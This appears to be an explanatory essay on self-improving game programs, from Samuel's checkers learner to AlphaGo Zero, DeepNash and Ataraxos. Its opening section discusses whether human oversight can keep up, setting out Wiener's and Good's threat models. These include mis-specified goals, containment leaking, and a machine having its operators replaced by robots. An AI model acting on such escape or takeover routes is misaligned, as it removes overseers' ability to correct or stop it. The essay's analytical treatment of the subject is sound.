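# Self-improving AI that surpasses people at strategic games: can human oversight keep up?

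## The worry about learning machines that beat their makers at games

Self-improving game programs get better at a game by playing it, with little or no human instruction in how to play well. They have surpassed the best human players at checkers, chess, Go, poker and Stratego, some within hours or days of starting to train. Since 1960, such programs have led people to worry that machines will escape effective human control in matters far more important than games if they can improve themselves, take in more information than people and act faster. The standard answer, which is nearly as old, is that a machine does only what its makers have told it to do, so nothing in it could escape.

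Both positions appeared in the journal *Science* within five months of each other, and the dispute began with a program that played checkers.

### A program that outplayed its programmer

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes Arthur Samuel's spare-time project at IBM. The computer started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, such as mobility. It learned how much each feature should count partly by self-play, or training against copies or earlier versions of itself. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better checkers than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

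Those hours changed the program's policy, the rule by which a system chooses its next action in each situation. Samuel wrote the procedure for revising the policy, but not the policy that resulted.

The program was no champion. Partway through an early series of 28 games, fairly good amateurs found it tricky but beatable, and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". Accounts differ on how long it kept its lead over its maker, Samuel. In *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Norbert Wiener wrote that the machine beat Samuel "rather consistently" for a considerable period, but that Samuel, who was no checkers expert, won again after a little instruction and practice. A year later, in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) wrote that the program was consistently beating Samuel. In a draft epilogue to the work, *Some Experiments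 in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel recalled that even players below master level had found ways to lead a later version into positions it handled very badly, and he called its progress "more a triumph of brute speed" than proof of a good method.

The general warning that follows is based on a machine that played like a decent amateur. Its limited skill matters less than it might seem, because the warning is about machines that outplay their makers, and this one did so for a while.

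### Wiener's argument

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) argued in four steps against both parts of a comforting belief, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and that people can therefore step in and change its course whenever they like.

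Wiener began with unforeseen strategies. A game program with fixed weights for factors such as pieces and mobility plays rigidly, so a trick that beats it once will always beat it. The trick stops working if the program revises its weights based on past games. Wiener estimated that such a checkers program needed 10 to 20 hours to overtake its programmer, rather more than Samuel's own figure. He credited these programs with originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy, although they could weigh only a narrow list of factors.

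The next step in Wiener's argument is that understanding may come too late. He granted that people can probably comprehend, sooner or later, any machine they are able to build, but argued that nothing guarantees they will do so before the machine has finished its task, or even within a given number of years. People may remain free to criticise what a machine does, but the criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". This can happen with any machine that is fast and precise enough, even if it is no cleverer than its maker.

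The third step concerns oversight, meaning people's ability to see what a system does, judge it and correct it in time. They need both the power to stop a machine and the information that would justify stopping it, and they must react quickly enough to use them. Wiener compared the lack of such information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because no signal comes back about where the limbs are. Similarly, someone in charge of a fast machine can have a working off switch but no way of knowing when to use it.

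One of Wiener's illustrations shows that the danger depends on how quickly a process does damage compared with how quickly people find out, rather than on raw speed. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory was slow by a computer's standards, but it made bottles faster than its owner could learn whether anyone wanted them. Wiener wrote that two controllers on very different time scales work badly together, whichever is faster.

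People who quote Wiener's conclusion often drop its condition. He argued that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they must be certain beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". When they can still correct the machine, a badly chosen goal is a nuisance they can fix on the second attempt. His gravest example was a machine that learns from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival.

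Present-day systems are usually given their purpose as a reward, a number that training pushes them to maximize, such as 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. Samuel had already noticed how much such a choice can matter. His checkers program was built to treat having more pieces than the opponent as good. If the sign of that one term were reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. A footnote describes a subtler failure. The program adjusted its scoring so that its estimate of a position matched the result of looking several moves ahead. A score that merely counted the squares on the board would match every time but be worthless. Samuel prevented this by forcing the piece count into the score. In both cases a person had to supply the purpose, and more practice would not have corrected a wrong one.

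Wiener's argument from checkers does not extend to every task, as he acknowledged in the later book. A machine can learn a task in this way, he wrote, only if the task has a clear and objective test of success. Without one, the task resembles the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning. This limits the worry, since much of human life has no agreed score. But people who want a machine to do work of that kind will be tempted to invent a score. That score then becomes the machine's purpose, and the worry applies to whether it was chosen well.

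### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In lines reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he said, nothing comes out that has not gone in. Any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise believes either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

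Samuel's criticism was fair for part of what Wiener had written. Wiener had compared the intelligent machine to a clever slave who ends up ruling a duller master, and had warned that the machine dominance predicted by the novelist Samuel Butler was coming "nearer and nearer". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, dates Butler's prediction that people would become "the inferior race" to 1863. Talk of slaves and races suggests a machine with ambitions of its own, and Samuel was right that nothing in a checkers program warranted that.

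The four steps, however, do not require the machine to have a will. The weak point in Samuel's reply is the phrase about subsidiary intentions. Suppose a programmer intends the machine to win, and the machine derives from this a policy of giving up the centre early. The derivation may follow the rules faultlessly, but the programmer never intended that policy, might not recognise it on the board, and might object on seeing what it led to. Wiener accepted that in one sense the designer built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but argued that a designer who had also foreseen all of it should have had no difficulty in beating the machine.

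The remark about genies fails for a similar reason. Some of Wiener's stories feature a hostile spirit, but his argument rests on W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. The argument does not depend on the paw being malicious, only on its granting what they asked for instead of what they meant. The story therefore applies to a machine that follows its instructions exactly and has no desires of its own. Wiener could accept Samuel's premise that the machine does as instructed and use it to support his argument.

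Samuel had a better argument, which is clearer in the *Fortune* article. Burck reports him as holding that people can make a machine do cleverer things only by first understanding more themselves, and that their control will grow with their understanding. If that were always true, understanding a machine too late would never become a serious problem, because nobody could build it until they understood it.

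The two men disagree mainly about whether building a machine requires understanding it, and Samuel's own program is evidence against his position. He understood the learning procedure completely, but he did not know beforehand what weights it would settle on, and the procedure was meant to work without that knowledge. He told *Fortune* that the machine won because it carried out in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He seems not to have noticed that this also weakens his case, since a person who needs years to retrace a decision cannot review it in time to approve it beforehand.

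Samuel did allow one exception in principle, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. He guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. His 1959 paper had set aside the "neural-net" approach, in which reward and punishment shape a randomly connected network, as far from practical. Today's strongest game programs and language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) are neural networks. They are not copies of the brain, but their makers specify far less of their inner workings than Samuel did of his program's, which makes it harder to defend the claim that control grows with understanding.

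Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. But in the same comments he agreed with one of Wiener's conclusions. Wiener had written in the early 1950s that the danger in machines was only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not an independent will, and Samuel thought this was still valid. A machine that pursues a badly chosen purpose faster than anyone can check would fit that description.

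### Good's further step

Wiener's machines learn to play better, but people still design them. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered machines that could design other machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he thought the old line that a computer does only what it is programmed to do had "begun to wear thin" now that computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems. He outlined a plan in which people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to build one with that of a baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

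In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement.

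The first part of this is close to true by definition. An "explosion" also requires each round of improvement to make the next one quicker or larger. If each generation of machines takes half as long to design as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into twice the time the first one took, but if each takes twice as long because the easy gains have gone, progress keeps slowing. Good had considered in 1962 whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that there was none. He also guessed that all this would happen in 1978, which is a reason to treat his other forecasts with some care, although the logic does not depend on the date.

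Good raised an alarm, but he also opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition relies on the machine itself to solve the problem of control. By 1964, Samuel accepted that programs would one day direct a machine to design and build a more powerful one, but he held that people would first have to show it how.

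### Three claims that get run together

Much of the confusion in this debate, then and since, comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that a machine is *better than people at a task*, which is a claim about results that a match can settle. The second is that it *improves without people*, which concerns where its skill comes from. The third is that it is *beyond correction*, meaning that people cannot change what it does, or stop it, in time to matter.

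Wiener himself went from saying that learning programs outplay their programmers to saying that they "thus most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The qualifier "completely effective" makes this claim defensible, because a programmer who cannot predict the program's moves has lost one kind of control. But Samuel could still return his checkers program to an earlier state by hand whenever its learning went wrong, without having to beat it.

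The bottle factory, by contrast, is no better at business than its owner and learns nothing, yet it acts too quickly to be corrected in time. Superior skill is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for loss of control. Machines can also improve with more or less human involvement. Samuel's program generated its own practice games, but a person supplied the goal and the list of 38 features from which it chose.

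The program was also easy to contain, meaning that people could keep it from affecting anything outside the channels they allowed it. Its outputs were console lights and a printer, and its inputs were switches and punched cards. Good saw that this containment might not last. Cutting a machine's power requires someone willing and able to do it, and in a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good argued that being ready to do so would not be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could recommend who its operators should be and later have robots replace them.

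### The chain of steps

The worry comes true in full only if several steps hold together, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A program that wins at Go supports the first step below but provides almost no evidence for the last. Only the third step, in which machines design their successors, is optional. Machines could outpace their overseers without it, though it would shorten the time available for everything else.

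1. **Practice carries machines past people.** A system improves by its own play or trial and error until it exceeds human skill. This fails if such training stalls below human level, or if the skill collapses against an opponent who plays in an unfamiliar way.
2. **The method works outside games.** Self-generated practice also produces skill at tasks that matter, where no rulebook settles who has won. This fails if the method needs a clean score and most important work has none.
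3. **Machines improve machines.** AI takes over a growing share of the work of building better AI, and progress speeds up. This fails if each gain makes the next one harder to find, or if research keeps waiting on something AI cannot hurry.
4. **Oversight falls behind.** Systems act too fast, or for reasons too hard to follow, for people to judge them in time. This fails if people can slow the consequential decisions down, or if weaker judges can reliably check stronger systems.
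5. **The purpose is wrong.** What training rewards differs from what people want, and the difference grows costly as the system becomes more capable. If the two match closely enough, weak oversight does much less harm.
6. **Nobody stops it.** Containment leaks, the off switch comes too late, or the people who could hold back press on because they expect a rival to do so. This fails if the barriers hold against a capable system, or if developers and governments can agree on limits and keep to them.

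## How a program improves by playing against itself

When a program plays a copy of itself, both players have the same knowledge, so improvement comes from search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. A program plays better when it searches than when it chooses moves at a glance. Training therefore adjusts its quick judgement until it agrees with the results of the search, and the next search starts from that better judgement. Programs have learned from self-play in much this way since 1959.

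### Samuel's version

Samuel's checkers program judged a position by a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compares the two sides on one feature of the board, such as mobility, and each w sets how much that feature counts. The sum used 16 of the 38 features on Samuel's list at a time, plus a separate, fixed term for the piece count.

To choose a move, the program looked at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 when captures were pending. It scored the position at the end of each sequence and worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. This produced a second, "backed-up" score for the current position. Samuel trusted this score more because crude scoring matters less the further ahead a program looks. For example, counting pieces becomes a good guide only after an exchange is over.

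The program learned by closing the gap between the two kinds of score. After each move, it subtracted the score it had saved for its previous position from the backed-up score of the current one. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, so features that had raised it needed more weight and those that had lowered it needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature's contribution agreed in sign with delta, and reset the weights from that record. It moved any feature that repeatedly ranked last to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top.

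For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This drastic change was meant to move Alpha away from a set of weights that no small change could improve, even though better sets existed.

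The first trials were erratic. Over 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Bad play by the opponent also misled the program, because a score that rises after a blunder looks the same as a score that was too low to begin with. Samuel then made the corrections smaller when delta was positive, introduced new features a quarter as often, and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games Alpha lost 4 times instead of 12, but the two counts are not strictly comparable because a programming error had switched off Beta's updates for part of that series. Odd gaps remained in what the program had learned, and after 28 games it could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

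### One turn of the AlphaGo Zero loop

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind kept Samuel's principle but replaced nearly everything else. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had started by imitating human experts, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described the method in *Nature* in 2017.

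A neural network replaces the weighted sum. It is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, together written as θ (theta). The network takes in a position and produces a list of probabilities, **p**, and a value estimate, v. The list gives one probability for each possible move and is a first guess at the policy. The value estimate is a prediction of how well the game will turn out from this position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

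Training repeats four steps.

1. **Guess.** The network produces **p** and v for the current position.
2. **Search.** The program runs 1,600 simulations from that position. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position not yet examined, asks the network to evaluate it, and passes the value back up the line. The search ends with a new list of probabilities, **π** (pi), based on how often the simulations chose each move.
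3. **Play.** The program picks a move according to **π** and does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. **Train.** The program adjusts θ so that, in the positions from those games, **p** moves closer to **π** and v moves closer to z.

The improved network goes back to step 1. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as becoming "its own teacher". The description is fair provided that "teacher" refers to the search, because without the search the network would only learn to repeat its own guesses.

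For the first 30 moves of each game, DeepMind had the program choose moves in proportion to **π** instead of always playing the one with the highest probability. It also added random noise to the network's guesses at the start of each search, so that no move was permanently ruled out. Each updated network then played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating games only if it won more than 55% of them.

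### How the search decides where to look

A Go position can offer hundreds of moves, so the simulations cannot treat them all equally. At each position along a line, the program picks the move with the largest Q + U. Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move. U is a bonus for moves that have had little attention:

U = k × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

P is the network's initial probability for the move, taken from **p**. N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and "total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves available in that position. The constant k sets how much the search explores. The bonus is large when P is high and N is low. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries other moves.

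This can override the network's ranking of moves. For example, suppose there are three moves, k is 1, and four simulations have run. The network rates move A highest, but the only simulation of move B gave a better result.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The total is 4 and its square root is 2, so the bonus for A is 0.60 × 2 ÷ 4 = 0.30. Move B has the highest sum, and the fifth simulation follows it. Say the network evaluates the position at the end of that line at 0.50. B's average rises to 0.40, and B is chosen again. If the next two simulations through B each return 0.40, the table becomes:

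| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

B now has the most visits. If the search stopped here, **π** would be the visit shares: 43% for A, 57% for B and 0% for C. The network had guessed 60%, 30% and 10%, so three simulations have reversed the order of the top two moves.

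If B keeps returning 0.40, the search runs two more simulations on B and then goes back to A, whose bonus has been growing. On the same assumptions, C gets its first visit at the 25th simulation. With 1,600 simulations per move, the search usually tests even the candidates that the network rates poorly, so it has some chance of finding the network's mistakes.

### What the training minimises

Step 4 needs a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from where they should be. That number is the loss:

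l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. If the network gave this position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The second term compares the two lists of probabilities. **π**ᵀ log **p** is the sum, over all moves, of each move's search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability for it. The minus sign makes the total positive. In the example, the term is 0.91. If the network had guessed 43% and 57% from the start, it would have been 0.68, the lowest value possible for that **π**. Training reduces the term towards that minimum, which moves **p** towards **π**.

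The third term is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in θ, multiplied by a constant c, which DeepMind set to 0.0001. It discourages extreme values that fit only a few particular games. The program then shifts every number in θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with thousands of positions at a time.

The first term also serves the same purpose as Samuel's fixed piece count. AlphaGo Zero trains its value estimate on the game's actual result instead of its own later scores, so people don't have to supply a measure of who is ahead.

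The program is much stronger with search than when it relies on its network alone. Silver and colleagues measured the difference on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Even after 40 days of training to match its own search, the network rated only 3,055 when it simply played the move it gave the highest probability, compared with 5,185 when it used search.

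### What the training runs produced

DeepMind ran AlphaGo Zero twice, first for 3 days with a smaller network and then for 40 days with one twice as deep. Silver, Hubert and colleagues later applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go, training a separate network for each game (*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, *Science*, December 2018). Shogi is Japanese chess, in which captured pieces change sides and return to the board. AlphaZero played against the reigning champion programs, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi.

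| Run | Training time | Passed an established program | Match after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, after 36 hours | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | — | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
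| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours | Won 61% of games against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. It used almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and used some hand-made features.

The hours in the table are somewhat misleading because they don't show how many chips were running at once. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one. The *Nature* paper does not give how many chips AlphaGo Zero used to generate its games, but an outside analysis, also called *AlphaGo Zero*, estimates it. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, take about 6,000 days of computing, so finishing in three days requires around 2,000 chips. The analysis reports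 that Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team confirmed this figure. The training was quick because thousands of simulated games can run side by side.

It also took millions of games, 4.9 million in the three-day run and 29 million in the 40-day run. An earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), gives AlphaZero's totals as 44 million for chess and 24 million for shogi. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. A program learning by self-play gains far less from each game than a person does, but makes up for it by playing millions of games quickly.

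The learning curves in both papers rise steeply at first and then begin to flatten. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beyond AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 in a day and a half, while the larger network took 40 days to reach 5,185. In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps and gained little after that. Part of the slowdown comes from how strength is measured, because games between strong chess players are mostly drawn, which compresses ratings at the top. The training method also gives a reason to expect slower improvement. The network learns from its disagreements with the search, so it has less to learn as it absorbs what the search can find. A larger network can absorb more, which is probably why the 40-day run got further.

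### What people still supplied

AlphaZero was the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely). It used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. It started with some built-in knowledge, which the *Nature* paper lists even though it describes the learning as "tabula rasa", a blank slate.

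The rules are the most valuable item because they provide a perfect simulator. When the search tries a move and a reply, it computes exactly the board that would result. AlphaGo Zero could therefore examine 1,600 continuations for every move it played, with no errors about what each move would do. Very few activities outside games can be simulated this accurately.

People also supplied the reward, which took some care even in Go. Many of the program's early games would have stopped before the players had settled the boundaries of their territory, and human scoring rules are not well defined for such games. DeepMind therefore trained the program with a stricter scoring system that gives a result for any position. For chess and shogi, it declared any game that ran past a set length a draw. People met Wiener's requirement of a clear and objective test of success by choosing one that a machine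 could apply.

DeepMind also designed the learning algorithm, including the loss, the selection rule and the network, which it adapted from image recognition to fit the grid of the board. It built into AlphaGo Zero the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, so every position gave eight training examples. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, because chess lacks it, but at Go it still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

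Nobody gave the program any advice about how to play well. To see what difference this made, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It became very good at this, predicting about 60% of them correctly. The self-taught network was worse at predicting human moves, yet it was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. However, it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things a human beginner learns.

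### When self-play goes round in circles

In chess and Go both players see the whole board, so every position has a best move that does not depend on guessing what the opponent is hiding. In hidden-information games, such as poker and Stratego, players cannot see everything that matters, so the value of a move depends on how the opponent behaves and on what the opponent can infer from the player's habits. For example, a bluff in poker works only if the player sometimes bets the same way with a strong hand. Self-play can go badly wrong in such games, even in one as simple as rock-paper-scissors, where the only hidden information is the other player's simultaneous choice.

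Suppose a program is learning rock-paper-scissors, and version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 trains against it and learns to always play paper. Version 3 beats version 2 with scissors, and version 4 beats version 3 with rock. Each new version wins every game against the one before, so a chart of those wins would suggest steady progress, even though after three rounds of training version 4 plays the same strategy as version 1.

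The solution is to aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option at random a third of the time. No opponent can exploit a player who does this, although the player also gains no advantage over someone who always plays rock. In any symmetric two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium player can expect to at least break even in the long run against any opponent.

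A program can reach a balanced strategy by training against the average of all its past versions instead of only the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, after one version plays rock and the next plays paper, the best reply to the average is paper again. Scissors becomes the best reply only once paper dominates the history. The switches come more and more slowly, and each option's share of the whole history approaches a third. But only the average settles. The latest version still plays a single option and is as easy to beat as ever, so the program has to store or approximate the average.

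A related method that takes less computation is to keep a small pool of past versions. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes a program for Generals.io, an online war game in which most of the map is hidden. In an early phase, the program trained against a pool of three earlier versions. Whenever it won more than 60% of its games, a copy of it joined the pool and the oldest member dropped out. This made the program robust to more than one style of play, which falls short of an equilibrium but is much better than cycling through the same strategies.

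The other way is regularisation, which here means a penalty for moving too far from some reference policy. If the reference policy plays rock, paper and scissors equally often and the penalty has a strength of 1, the best response gives each option a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its expected payoff, with a win counting 1 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who plays 43% rock, 33% paper and 23% scissors, a program would play 100% paper without the penalty, but only 40% with it. The response to that is 37% scissors, and in the response after that no option is above 35%. The program still cycles through the options, but each response is closer to equal thirds. If the penalty is a tenth as strong, the first response is 91% paper, and the program goes back to switching heavily from one option to the next.

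Equal thirds happens to be the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, but in most games the reference policy is not the equilibrium, and a program that a strong penalty holds close to it will never play well. The penalty has to be strong enough to stop the circling without keeping the program weak, and much of the recent progress has come from getting this balance right.

*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepNash, a DeepMind program for a game in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret. Its training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, penalises the program for moving away from a reference policy. Once training settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference and training starts again. The penalty stops the program from circling among strategies, and updating the reference keeps it from being tied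 to its starting point. DeepNash learned a policy and applied it directly, without any search, because its makers judged the game too long and the hidden possibilities too many. It reached the level of human experts, though not of the very best.

Three years later a university team surpassed the best human players with a program called Ataraxos. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) attribute this mainly to coordinating the strength of the penalty with the size of each change to the policy, two settings that others had tended to adjust separately. Both are large early in training, so the program improves quickly without starting to circle. They then shrink together, so the penalty stops holding the program back. The timing mattered a great deal. Relaxing the penalty too slowly left the program underdeveloped, while relaxing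 it too fast gave quick gains, after which the play lost its randomness, learning stalled and the result was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also brought search back. A second network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples possible arrangements from it, plays out candidate moves on each, and makes one more small, penalised adjustment to its policy before moving. Search raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218 on its developers' Elo scale. The penalty is as important here as in training. When the developers removed the part that keeps the search close to the trained policy, the rating fell to 1,733, well below its rating without search, because the search had found moves that worked only against the program's own peculiarities.

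Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, and that training their own program cost less than $8,000. The ratio of about 500 is rough, because the DeepNash figure rests partly on one of its authors' memory of how long training took. The numbers of games are more certain. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion, compared with 160 million for Sokota and colleagues' program.

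The guarantee that an equilibrium player cannot be exploited holds only for two players with directly opposed interests. With three players, or with partners, an equilibrium policy may do badly if the others follow a different one. Ataraxos's method also produced strong programs for a cooperative card game and a team game, but the evidence that it works there comes from results rather than a theorem. Even in two-player games, a trained program only approximates the equilibrium, so it may have weaknesses that playing against its own copies never exposes.

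### A better player, the same method

During the 40 days of AlphaGo Zero's longer run, learning changed only θ, the numbers inside the network. The loss, the selection rule, the design of the network and the number of simulations per move stayed the same. The program became far better at Go, but it did not get better at designing Go programs. It outputs only a move and a value estimate, so it cannot propose a better loss.

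A stronger player generates better games, and training on those games makes it stronger still. This feedback is why progress is so fast at first. But the training procedure itself doesn't change, and progress levels off once that procedure reaches its limits.

Improvements to the procedure came from people. Samuel rewrote the learning rules after his first series of games went wrong and before he began the second. DeepMind's researchers changed the design of AlphaGo's network in two ways, and in their tests each change added roughly 600 Elo points. The developer of the Generals.io program found that self-play kept producing the same reckless attacker, and fixed this by adding small rewards for gaining land, army and castles. The cost of learning Stratego fell by a factor of hundreds because researchers had better ideas, and DeepNash's skill at the game played no part in those ideas.

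The line between player and method is slightly blurred. Samuel wanted his program to invent its own features and reported that nobody had a satisfactory way to do it. Neural networks now routinely learn features during training, a job that fell to the designer in 1959. AlphaGo Zero also automated a small part of adjusting the method itself. A separate procedure tuned the settings of its search, and before the 40-day run DeepMind used the network from the 3-day run to tune them again, so the product of one run helped adjust the method for the next. But the procedure could only change settings that people had made adjustable, and people decided when to run it.

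Good's intelligence explosion requires much more than this. The system in training would have to be good at the researchers' job, which is a different skill from playing Go. It would have to notice why learning has stalled, think of a different network or loss, test it, and pass the better method on to its successor.

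## How far machines surpass people at strategic games, and how they still lose

A fixed training procedure has been enough for programs to surpass the best human players at most of the strategic games that researchers have seriously attempted. Researchers usually measure the programs' lead as a gap in Elo ratings, which reflect average results against a particular pool of opponents. A program can therefore be far stronger than any professional by this measure and still have a weakness so serious that a person who knows how to exploit it can win.

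### What an Elo rating measures

The Elo scale converts the difference d between two ratings into an expected score for the higher-rated player:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. When the rating gap d is 400, the exponent is −1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. That player is expected to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Each further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a gap of 800 gives 100 to 1.

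Ratings change after every game by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant the organisers choose. With K = 10, a 400-point favourite gains 0.9 points for a win and drops 9.1 for a loss.

The formula can also convert results into a rating gap. AlphaZero's 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish gave it 574.5 points out of 1,000, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 52 points, because so many draws pull the score towards a half. The larger AlphaGo Zero network was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Taken literally, that gap means AlphaGo Lee should win about one game in 4,000, which a match of 100 games is too short to test.

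These ratings don't measure general ability. AlphaGo Zero's Go rating of 5,185 can't be compared with chess ratings, and its network cannot play chess. Even within one game, a rating is meaningful only relative to those of other players in the pool, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any predicted result.

Giving each player a single number also forces the results into a ranking. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B 400 above C, then A must be 800 above C. No set of ratings can describe players who beat each other in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do.

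### The record against people

The games in this table make quite different demands, and the strength of the evidence varies too.

| Game | What it demands | Program | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Long calculation with the whole board in view | Deep Blue, 1997 | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Go | Choosing among hundreds of moves, and judging which groups of stones will survive | AlphaGo, 2016 and 2017 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 and Ke Jie 3–0 |
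| Six-player poker | Bluffing and betting against several opponents with hidden cards | Pluribus, 2019 | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |
| StarCraft II | Running an economy and an army in real time, with much of the map hidden | AlphaStar, 2019 | Ranked above 99.8% of players on the official ladder |
| Diplomacy | Negotiating alliances in ordinary language, and judging whom to trust | Cicero, 2022 | Top 10% of those who played more than one game in an online league |
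| Stratego | Bluffing and inference over hundreds of moves, with 40 secret pieces a side | DeepNash, 2022 | Won 42 of 50 ranked games |
| | | Ataraxos, 2025 | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer |
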